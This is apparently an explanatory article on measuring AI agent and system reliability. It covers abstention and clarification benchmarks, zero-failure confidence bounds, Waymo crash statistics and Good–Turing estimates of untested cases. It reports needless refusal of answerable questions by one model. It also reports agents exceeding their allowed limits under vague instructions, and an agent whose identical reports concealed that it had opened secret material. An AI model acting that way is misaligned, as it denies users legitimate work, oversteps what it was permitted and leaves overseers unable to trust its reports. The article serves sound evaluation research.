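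### Results from the newest models

More recent models are much better at recognising plainly unanswerable questions. *SAGE-QA* (2026) uses an established dataset of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages cannot answer. Leading commercial models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of these unanswerable questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open-weight models without extra training.

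*EarthRecord* (2026) has agents use tools to answer questions about satellite images. Twelve of its questions lack sufficient evidence, and each agent attempted them three times. The agents also had to recognise changes in the landscape, in questions that did have answers:

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
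| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra refused every unanswerable question, but it also refused many answerable ones, typically after two tool calls and mostly without opening an image. It refused 25 recognition questions on all three attempts. Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time, so the evidence was available, but GPT-6 Astra had not looked for it. Twelve unanswerable questions are too few to rank the models, but in some of the best ones, needless refusal now seems to be a bigger fault than answering unanswerable questions.

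### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent's wrong guess can do damage before anyone reads its answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives coding agents vague instructions for maintaining computer systems. The agents usually guessed and carried on, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs they exceeded at least one limit on what they should do. Signs that an action could have wide effects barely made them more cautious.

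The most detailed comparison so far is *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which adapts 48 practical tasks, such as setting file permissions and scheduling meetings. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either vague or missing. *AM-BENCH* tests five models, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and runs its tools). With three attempts at each version, this comes to 20,160 runs.

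In the complete version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the blurred version, it must provide "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal gives only the file's location. Huang and colleagues separately scored completion, which means producing the required result by the required steps, and compliance, which means breaking none of the task's rules. A run succeeded if it met both criteria.

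| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. The second kind of failure is harder to spot because the work gets done and looks normal. In one task, an agent opened secret material in only some of 12 runs but wrote byte-for-byte identical reports in all of them, so an evaluator who looked only at the reports would not have noticed.

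### Why rankings change

The models that did best on complete tasks did not do best on incomplete ones. The figures below are averages over the four harnesses, and the last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Success on complete tasks | Success on incomplete tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17.0% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 13.6% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 24.8% | 30% |
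| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 23.7% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 19.5% | 30% |

A complete task tests how well an agent carries out instructions. An incomplete task also tests how well it finds or guesses what is missing, and an agent can be good at one of these skills and poor at the other. The top three models scored within two points of one another on complete tasks, so changes in their order on incomplete tasks may mean little. However, GLM-5.3 went from 15 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on complete tasks to almost 7 points ahead on incomplete ones.

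The harness also affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for clarification in 47% of runs on incomplete tasks with a harness called NullClaw, but in only 3% with one called OpenClaw. The robot's makers would therefore have to test their language model inside the software they plan to use. The agents' ranking also depended on whether they had to succeed at least once in three attempts or all three times, which matters for judging reliability.

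### Unanswered requests and undisclosed rules

Huang and colleagues recorded agents' requests for clarification, but nobody answered them. An agent that stopped to ask what the goal was usually left the task unfinished and received a failing score, even though asking may well have been the right thing to do. Agents asked in 31.8% of the runs with no goal, so some of the 57.2-point fall in completion came from agents that were sensibly waiting for an answer.

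To correct for this, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent asked for information and replaced its result with the same agent's average on the complete task. This reduced the gap in completion between tasks with unclear goals and their complete versions from 57 points to about 42. The correction may be too large, because it assumes that the user would supply everything missing and ignores any rule the agent had broken before asking. It may also be too small, because at least one harness ran in a non-interactive mode and agents might ask more often when somebody is there to reply.

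Constraint scoring is a more serious problem, because agents lost marks for breaking rules they were never given. In the complete version of a meeting-scheduling task, the instructions forbid opening "validation packets", and the tool that opens them carries a warning that they expose protected credentials and are not needed. The version with missing constraints omits both the prohibition and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that followed this instruction opened the packet and failed.

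The guidelines for writing the other tasks allowed similar invitations, so this is probably not an isolated case. The 4.7% compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that agents are careless about rules, and they followed the rules in 98.7% of runs when they had them. It is better evidence of how much can go wrong when a user forgets to state a rule and nothing in the tools suggests danger. Agents asked for clarification in only 4.9% of the runs without the rules, but they had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

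A fairer version of the test would remove the prohibition but keep the tool's warning, so that a careful agent could notice it. The robot's makers could do the same with the gate by leaving a "beware of the dog" sign in the camera image. They could also prevent the robot from opening any gates, so that a customer's omission would do no harm.

### The quality of an agent's questions

Pu and colleagues let their agents put questions to a second language model, which played the user. This model had the original instructions. It answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its own judgement about everything else. The results below are for 100 incomplete versions of tool-use tasks. A task counts as done if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

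| Model | Complete tasks | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

These models are about a year old, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Being able to ask questions raised the scores of both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. Even when allowed to ask, none of the four models matched its score on complete tasks, although the simulated user knew every missing detail.

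The agents' questions may explain part of this. Pu and colleagues used another language model to check the questions for faults. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, and Gemini 3 Flash for asking too little in 31%. Across all the models, asking too little was more common in failed runs (48%) than in runs overall (26%). The most common fault flagged was putting several questions in one message, but this may not be a fault, since it interrupts the person only once.

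Asking users more questions helps up to a point. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies agents that turn people's requests into database queries, and finds that they often stop asking while something is still unclear. Forcing them to keep asking improved the results. But when the target was ten questions, an average of only 4.8 concerned real ambiguities, while 2.9 were about unimportant details and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer.

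The value of a single question can be measured by how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use

ln P(correct answer | task and reply) − ln P(correct answer | task)

If the customer's reply raises the model's probability for the correct house number from 0.05 to 0.95, the question scores about 2.9. If the model asks "Is there anything else I should know?" and the customer says no, the probability stays at 0.05 and the question scores zero. Calculating the score requires the correct answer, which is another reason to keep the complete version. Li, Wu and Meng use the score in training because they found that models that were only told to ask questions either did so for every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

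Blurred instructions may be more dangerous than missing ones when someone is available to answer. Pu and colleagues noticed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail completely sometimes prompted them to ask. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but only 13.2% with a blurred one. Without replies, the success rate was lower with a missing goal than with a blurred one (12.5% against 25.0%), but with the correction for unanswered requests, it was higher (36.6% against 31.6%).

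Questions also take up people's time. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was a supervisor waiting to help, and in others a busy executive. Over 300 runs, it asked the executive 124 questions and improved its average progress through the tasks by 16.7 percentage points. It asked the supervisor 266 questions and improved by 25.6 points. The questions to the executive added an average of about 0.13 points each, and the additional 142 to the supervisor added about 0.06 each. Whether to ask the additional questions depends on how disruptive an interruption would be and how serious a mistake would be. A similar tradeoff applied when the robot edged forward to look round the van.

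The simulated user replied at once and always had the right information. A real customer may be in a meeting, or may reply with the wrong house number. The robot's makers should include versions of the test in which the reply is late, wrong or missing, and decide beforehand how long the robot should wait before taking the groceries back.

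## Working out what a run of successful tests shows

Suppose the makers repair whatever caused the robot's three failures in 1,000 dry crossings, and the repaired robot then makes 585 crossings without a failure. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 crossings has a more than 50% chance of making 585 crossings without a failure.

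### A bound from zero failures

If each crossing fails with probability p and the crossings are independent, the chance of n crossings in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators commonly rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

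p ≈ 3/n

A confidence bound is a limit on an unknown failure rate, calculated from test results at a stated confidence level (here 95%). After 585 crossings without a failure, the bound is 0.51%, just low enough to support the makers' promise that no more than 5% of ten-crossing deliveries will fail. After 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that a safety system needs about 4,600 failure-free tests to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and about 46,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Engineers ran about 46,000 tests on the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

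The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this robot's failure rate is below the bound, because that also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the test.

Good robots often fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.1%, five times better than the makers need, has only a 56% chance of completing 585 crossings without a failure. The makers can allow for one failure, but the bound then rises to about 4.7/n and they need about 925 crossings. They must choose a plan before they start. If they begin again after each failure, a robot that fails 0.51% of the time has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

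Littlewood cautiously advises treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the tests since the last repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault and nothing limits how bad that fault might be. But restarting the count after each repair also gives the makers another chance to pass by luck, even if the repair changed nothing. An evaluator should therefore ask how many earlier runs ended in failure and what the makers changed after each.

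A clean record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to expect. Littlewood cites a simple argument that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If the makers deploy 100 robots and each crosses 30 roads a day, the fleet makes 3,000 crossings daily. After 3,000 trial crossings without a failure, it would have about an even chance of getting through its first day without one.

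### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n rule requires independent tests, a system that stays the same, test cases drawn in the same way as cases in use, and a check that catches every failure.

Missed failures are the simplest to allow for. If reviewers notice only half of the occasions when a vehicle comes too close, 585 apparently clean crossings put the failure rate below about 1%, not 0.51%. The makers can estimate the share of failures that reviewers notice by staging some on a test track and mixing that footage with the real footage.

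To choose test cases that match real use, the makers could pick real orders at random and send the robot out at the times and to the places the customers requested. Testers often look for difficult crossings instead, which is a good way to find faults, but the resulting failure rate applies only to crossings chosen that way. Littlewood points out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, so a failure rate always describes a system in a particular setting. Even a random sample can miss rare kinds of situation entirely, and allowing for this needs a different calculation.

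The crossings are not independent if something affects several of them at once, as heavy rain might. Suppose the robot makes its 3,000 crossings on 300 deliveries, and the ten crossings in a delivery either all succeed or all fail. The makers then have only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

The makers can avoid this problem for their promise about deliveries by counting whole deliveries instead of crossings. If 59 deliveries pass without a failure, that is enough to show at 95% confidence that no more than 5% fail. This takes 590 crossings, almost the same number as before, but the crossings within a delivery no longer have to be independent, as long as the deliveries are independent of one another.

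### When the required rate is very low

Testing can establish a failure rate of 0.5%, but not the much lower rates required of aircraft. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about three times as many hours of testing, all without a failure.

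Extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as engineers repair it may not save them time. For one program, Butler and Finelli found that the trend would reach the required failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Engineers repair the most frequent faults early, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In one set of data from Littlewood, almost twelve times as much testing made a program less than four times as reliable. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

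Speeding up the tests helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours of testing shrink to about 16 months. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, so the benchmark has hardly changed.

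Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars with the same death rate as human-driven cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. Safer cars would have to drive even farther. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show in advance that driverless cars are safe enough, at least for deaths and injuries.

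### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million but only partly comparable with it. The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas.

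Waymo has ample evidence for less rare events. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about three instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 crashes per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The count could miss some serious crashes, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. But even with three more serious crashes, the bound would be only about a fifth of the human rate.

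The figures for single cities can mislead. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, because it had none in 8.6 million miles. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than Atlanta's human rate of 0.22. At the human rate, the chance of having no such crash over that distance is about 15%. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles, in which about ten would be expected at the human rate.

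Waymo's record does not meet all the conditions for a simple bound. It combines many software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The total is therefore good evidence about the fleet's past but weaker evidence about the latest release, which could have a new fault of the kind that led to the school-bus recall. The human rate is also an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and Waymo lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. These problems limit how far the result applies to other roads and later software, but they are unlikely to explain a 95% difference.

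### Adding what engineers already believe

Carmakers usually have some reason to think a car is safe before it first drives on the road. Bayesian inference can combine that belief with test results, but it normally needs a complete "prior", a distribution that gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that choosing a prior for convenience adds assumptions nobody has defended. If tests produce few or no failures, the data may never correct those assumptions.

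In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator states only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε". Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the system after the tests. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the goal is to show that a car's death rate is no higher than p, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developers' target, ε, is a hundred times lower, and θ is the prior confidence that they have met it.

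When no deaths occur, the worst distribution has only two possible rates. It puts all of θ at exactly ε, so the good cars are no better than they have to be. It puts the rest just above p, so the bad cars are unacceptable but as hard as possible to distinguish from the good ones. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

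With θ at 90%, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A good car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a bad one has a 47% chance. Driving that distance without a death therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which is just enough. The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million.

Most of this saving depends on θ:

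| Prior confidence that the target has been met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from their formula. At 50% the saving has almost disappeared. At 95% the evaluator already has the required confidence and needs no road test. A company that could set its own θ could therefore choose how much road testing it needed.

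Being 90% confident that an untested car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is also a strong assumption. Waymo's cars have about a twentieth of the human rate of serious crashes, though serious crashes are a different measure from deaths. Zhao and colleagues say evaluators can reasonably argue for beliefs of this form, but not necessarily for a target this strict. The target affects the required mileage much less than the confidence does. If the target is only ten times safer than human drivers, still with 90% confidence, the formula requires 76 million miles instead of 69 million.

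Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simulations, from verifying a simple backup system that can stop the car, or from the history of similar systems that passed the same checks. Evaluators need a long history to justify high confidence. Suppose the delivery robot's makers have 90% confidence that its failure rate is ten times lower than the 0.51% they need. They then need 162 clean crossings instead of 585. But if their confidence comes from ten earlier products, nine of which met a similar target, a cautious estimate is about 61%, the 95% lower bound on the success rate. They would then need about 540 clean crossings, hardly fewer than the 585 needed without any prior confidence. They also can't use the same trial crossings both to justify their prior confidence and as test results.

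By the same formula, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the ordinary calculation. The increase is so large because the worst distribution changes once a death has occurred. The good cars may now be almost perfect, and a death is then overwhelming evidence that the car is a bad one. An evaluator who adopts this method because it requires fewer miles when there are no deaths also has to accept the higher requirement if one occurs.

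Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new version of the car or to a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. That last figure is higher than the old version's because the evaluator has direct reasons to believe the old version is safe, but only a comparison to support the new one.

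### When tests repeat one another

All these calculations assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption. Its model has a second unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this equals the overall failure rate, the tests are independent. If it is close to 1, both failures and successes come in long runs, and a thousand successes in a row may be little more informative than one.

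In one of their examples, an evaluator is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Suppose the evaluator also has a 5% suspicion that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case, confidence changes like this:

| Tests without a failure | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 35,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
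| 300,000 | 43% |

A clean record at first makes it less plausible that the system is bad. But even a system that just meets the target of one failure in 100,000 tests should fail about three times in 300,000. Tests that can't reveal failures would produce a clean record indefinitely, so this explanation becomes more plausible as the record grows. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be unusually easy, or that the test oracle may fail to recognise failures.

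This result depends on assuming that a good system is no better than its target. If the evaluator is instead 75% confident that the system has no faults at all, more clean tests never lower confidence, but confidence levels off at about 94% and never reaches 95%. The 75% belief might be sensible for a simple shutdown system in a power station, but it isn't for a robot that uses a neural network to detect vehicles.

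An occasional isolated failure can give an evaluator more confidence than a perfect record, because it shows that the tests can detect a failure. Rather than wait for one, the makers can switch off the robot's vehicle sensor for a few supervised trials with a dummy car, and check that the robot fails and that the log records it.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

AI developers usually report the average share of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly. A user also needs to know how the failures are distributed, because a model that always fails the same 2% of questions can have the same 98% average as one that occasionally fails every question.

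*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency directly. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but their average chance of getting all 16 right was 86%.

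If a model's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, its chance of 16 correct answers would be its single-try score raised to the 16th power. The last column shows the result:

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
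| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than independent errors would predict, because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was either always right or always wrong on almost every question. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions a model never answered correctly, and the rest came from questions it answered correctly only sometimes. Gemini 4 Carbon was slightly more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol despite a lower average, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

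Which figure matters depends on what happens after a mistake. If someone checks each answer and can ask again, occasional errors do little harm, but a question the model always gets wrong remains a problem. A robot deciding whether to cross a road gets one attempt at each crossing and has to be right every time. If it used one of these models to interpret its camera images, visual perception would be a particular concern, because it accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

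Repeated attempts also inflate the apparent number of tests. A model that gave a correct answer in all 3,264 runs (six attempts at 544 questions) might seem to have a failure rate below 0.09% by the 3/n rule. But attempts at the same question aren't independent, so it is safer to count the 544 questions, which gives an upper bound of 0.55%. Counting each family of variants as one test would give 2.2%, but this is probably too cautious, since Kelly and colleagues found that failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others.

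Even the 0.55% would not measure how often a model fails in use. Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong at least once, so models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. To estimate their robot's failure rate, its makers would need to test it on a random sample of the images and messages it receives.

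## Estimating how much the tests have not reached

Even a large random sample of crossings can miss whole kinds of situation. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 crossings on randomly chosen orders, and the makers sort them by road surface, light, traffic and whatever blocks the view. One kind might be "wet road, dusk, light traffic, parked van". Some kinds appear hundreds of times, and 50 appear exactly once. Others never appear at all. Statisticians call the total probability of these unseen kinds the missing mass. The makers can estimate it without knowing what the unseen kinds are or how many there are:

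missing mass ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of cases. If 50 kinds were seen exactly once in 1,000 crossings, the next crossing has about a 5% chance of being of a new kind.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why the estimate works, but Good later forgot the details.

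Removing one crossing from the record shows why the estimate works. Its kind will be missing from the other 999 only if that kind appeared exactly once, which is true of 50 of the 1,000 crossings. A randomly chosen crossing therefore had a 5% chance of being new compared with all the others. The next crossing has almost the same chance, because it is compared with 1,000 crossings instead of 999. Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one case fewer. For the full sample, on average it is off by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here.

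Chance variation matters more. Chang and colleagues give an approximate 95% range of

f₁/n ± 1.96 √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If there are 20 of these, the missing mass is probably between 3.1% and 6.9%. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large samples the typical error is never more than about √(0.62/n), however common or rare the various kinds are. For 1,000 crossings that is 2.5 percentage points. A stricter guarantee, which holds for samples of any size, is too loose to help the makers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it in explaining language models' errors about facts that appear only once in their training data. At 95% confidence and 1,000 crossings, it allows an error of 16 points.

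The 5% is the total for all unseen kinds together. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives a limit on the probability of each one. After 1,000 crossings, the makers can be 95% confident that no unseen kind accounts for more than about 0.8% of crossings, so an unseen 5% would have to include at least seven kinds. If they had named one kind before the trials, such as flooded roads, and never encountered it, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.3% for that kind.

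### How finely to divide the cases

Suppose the makers divide the same 1,000 crossings more finely, by adding the number of pedestrians and the colour of any parked vehicle. Now 200 kinds appear exactly once, and the estimate is 20%. Neither figure is wrong, because "a new kind" means something different in each case. The estimate would be 100% if the makers treated every crossing as unique, and zero if they put all crossings in one category.

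An estimate of missing mass therefore means little without the list of categories behind it. The categories should reflect differences that could change what the robot ought to do or how well it does it. The colour of a van matters if the detector misses white vans in snow, but probably not otherwise. The makers should also choose the categories before they see the results, since they could otherwise lower the estimate by merging some of them.

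A kind that has appeared once is hardly better tested than one that has never appeared. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count a kind as under-supported if it has fewer than τ cases, where the evaluator chooses τ. The blind-spot mass, B, is the total probability of all such kinds:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over every kind x with fewer than τ cases

When τ is 1, this is the missing mass. Pal and colleagues then split a system's accuracy into two parts:

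accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported kinds + B × accuracy on under-supported kinds

If 20% of the robot's crossings are of under-supported kinds, and it is right in 80% of those and 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 95.2%. The equation behind this figure holds for any division of cases into two groups. Pal and colleagues call it a ceiling on accuracy, but it limits accuracy only if the system does badly on under-supported kinds, and a robot may handle a rare combination of familiar conditions well.

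Pal and colleagues' main finding is that, with τ set at 5, about 95% of the probability was under-supported in two very different datasets. They see this as a sign that the problem is general in machine learning. One dataset contained 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, which a model used to recognise activities such as walking or falling. The other contained 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code.

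The match is weak evidence of that, because both figures depend on how the researchers divided the data. Sorted only by activity, the wearable dataset has 307 recordings of walking and 122 of falling backwards, far more than five. The 95% appears only when the researchers also divide the recordings by small differences in tilt and intensity of movement. In a second wearable dataset, the blind-spot mass rose when they split 14 activities into 44 states and then into 78. In the hospital data, 94.9% corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions. The other 14 admissions are enough for at most two diagnosis codes with five or more cases each, which is unsurprising with so few patients and so many possible diagnoses.

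Pal and colleagues present the calculation as a Good–Turing method, but for their results they took each state's share of the records as its probability. This gives a state with no records a probability of zero. With τ at 1, the blind-spot mass is then always zero, so the robot example would give 0% instead of 5%.

The flaw matters less at higher thresholds, because raw shares also overstate the probability of rare states that happened to appear. For a threshold of five, a proper Good–Turing calculation counts the records in states with one to five records, instead of one to four. That would raise the hospital figure from 94.9% to at most 96.7%. The result depends far more on how the researchers divided the data.

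The method is more useful for comparing parts of one dataset. With a fixed set of categories, it shows which under-supported ones are most probable, so developers can collect more data on them.

### What the estimate leaves out

The missing mass estimates the probability of meeting something new, not the harm that would follow. A missing mass of 5% could consist of fairly harmless things, such as brass bands and ice-cream vans, or dangerous ones, such as tram lines and floods. If the robot fails on 0.3% of crossings of familiar kinds, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 5.3%, depending on how often it fails on the new kinds. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its risk, for example 0.2 for walking and 1 for a fall, but nobody can choose a weight for a situation they haven't thought of.

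Software testers sometimes use the estimate to put an upper limit on the chance of finding another bug. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species, where a species might be a path through the program. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) describes the reasoning, which is that the next test is no more likely to reveal a bug than to reach new code. This holds only if a test has to reach new code to reveal a bug. The robot's first three failures were on ordinary dry roads, so a low chance of meeting a new kind of crossing would not have meant a low chance of those failures.

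The makers also have to recognise a new kind when they meet one. If the robot's log has only the categories "dry" and "wet", a flooded road will be recorded as wet and not counted as new. The estimate will be too low, and the makers won't be able to tell from the log.

Cases that come in groups cause a similar error. A hailstorm during one delivery might affect ten crossings, so hail would count as a kind seen ten times instead of once. This lowers the estimate even though the makers have met hail only once. They can avoid this by counting deliveries instead of crossings, as they did for the failure rate. Finally, the estimate applies only to the conditions in which they collected the sample. A figure of 5% from July crossings does not apply to January.

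### Searching for failures

Testers can search for new situations instead of waiting for them to turn up. The robot's makers might use a simulator to vary the position of a van, the speed of a car and the depth of water until the robot fails. If 40 of 1,000 runs fail, they have 40 failures to investigate, probably far more than random trials would have produced. But they can't take 4% as the robot's failure rate, because the percentage also depends on how good the search is at finding failures.

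A search for failures can turn up ones too rare ever to occur in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the result of an automated search for prompts that make a language model misbehave "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation", meaning that it doesn't show how likely the model is to misbehave.

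*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a library of situations in which the car has to respond to a hazard. Waymo does not assign probabilities to these situations or use them to estimate a crash rate. Testing a car on every situation in such a library also does not guarantee that few hazards remain to be found. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many rare hazards, finding enough of them may be too expensive.

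The Good–Turing estimate is also unreliable during a search. Many software testers use fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs at random. Some fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make further changes to it, so each discovery makes related discoveries more likely. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises as the search goes on, whereas the Good–Turing estimate assumes it stays the same. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes other estimators that allow for it.

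Most safety tests for AI models also use selected cases. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by how well people know and understand the risks they test:

| Category | What the benchmarks test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks, with test cases chosen in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New forms of risks that people expect but do not fully understand | 33 |
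| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety tests usually overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

These numbers show where researchers have put their effort, not how much of the risk is unknown. A benchmark usually needs questions and a marking scheme, so it is hard to write one for something nobody has foreseen. It is easier to state what a benchmark leaves out, but only 72 of the 210 include such a statement.

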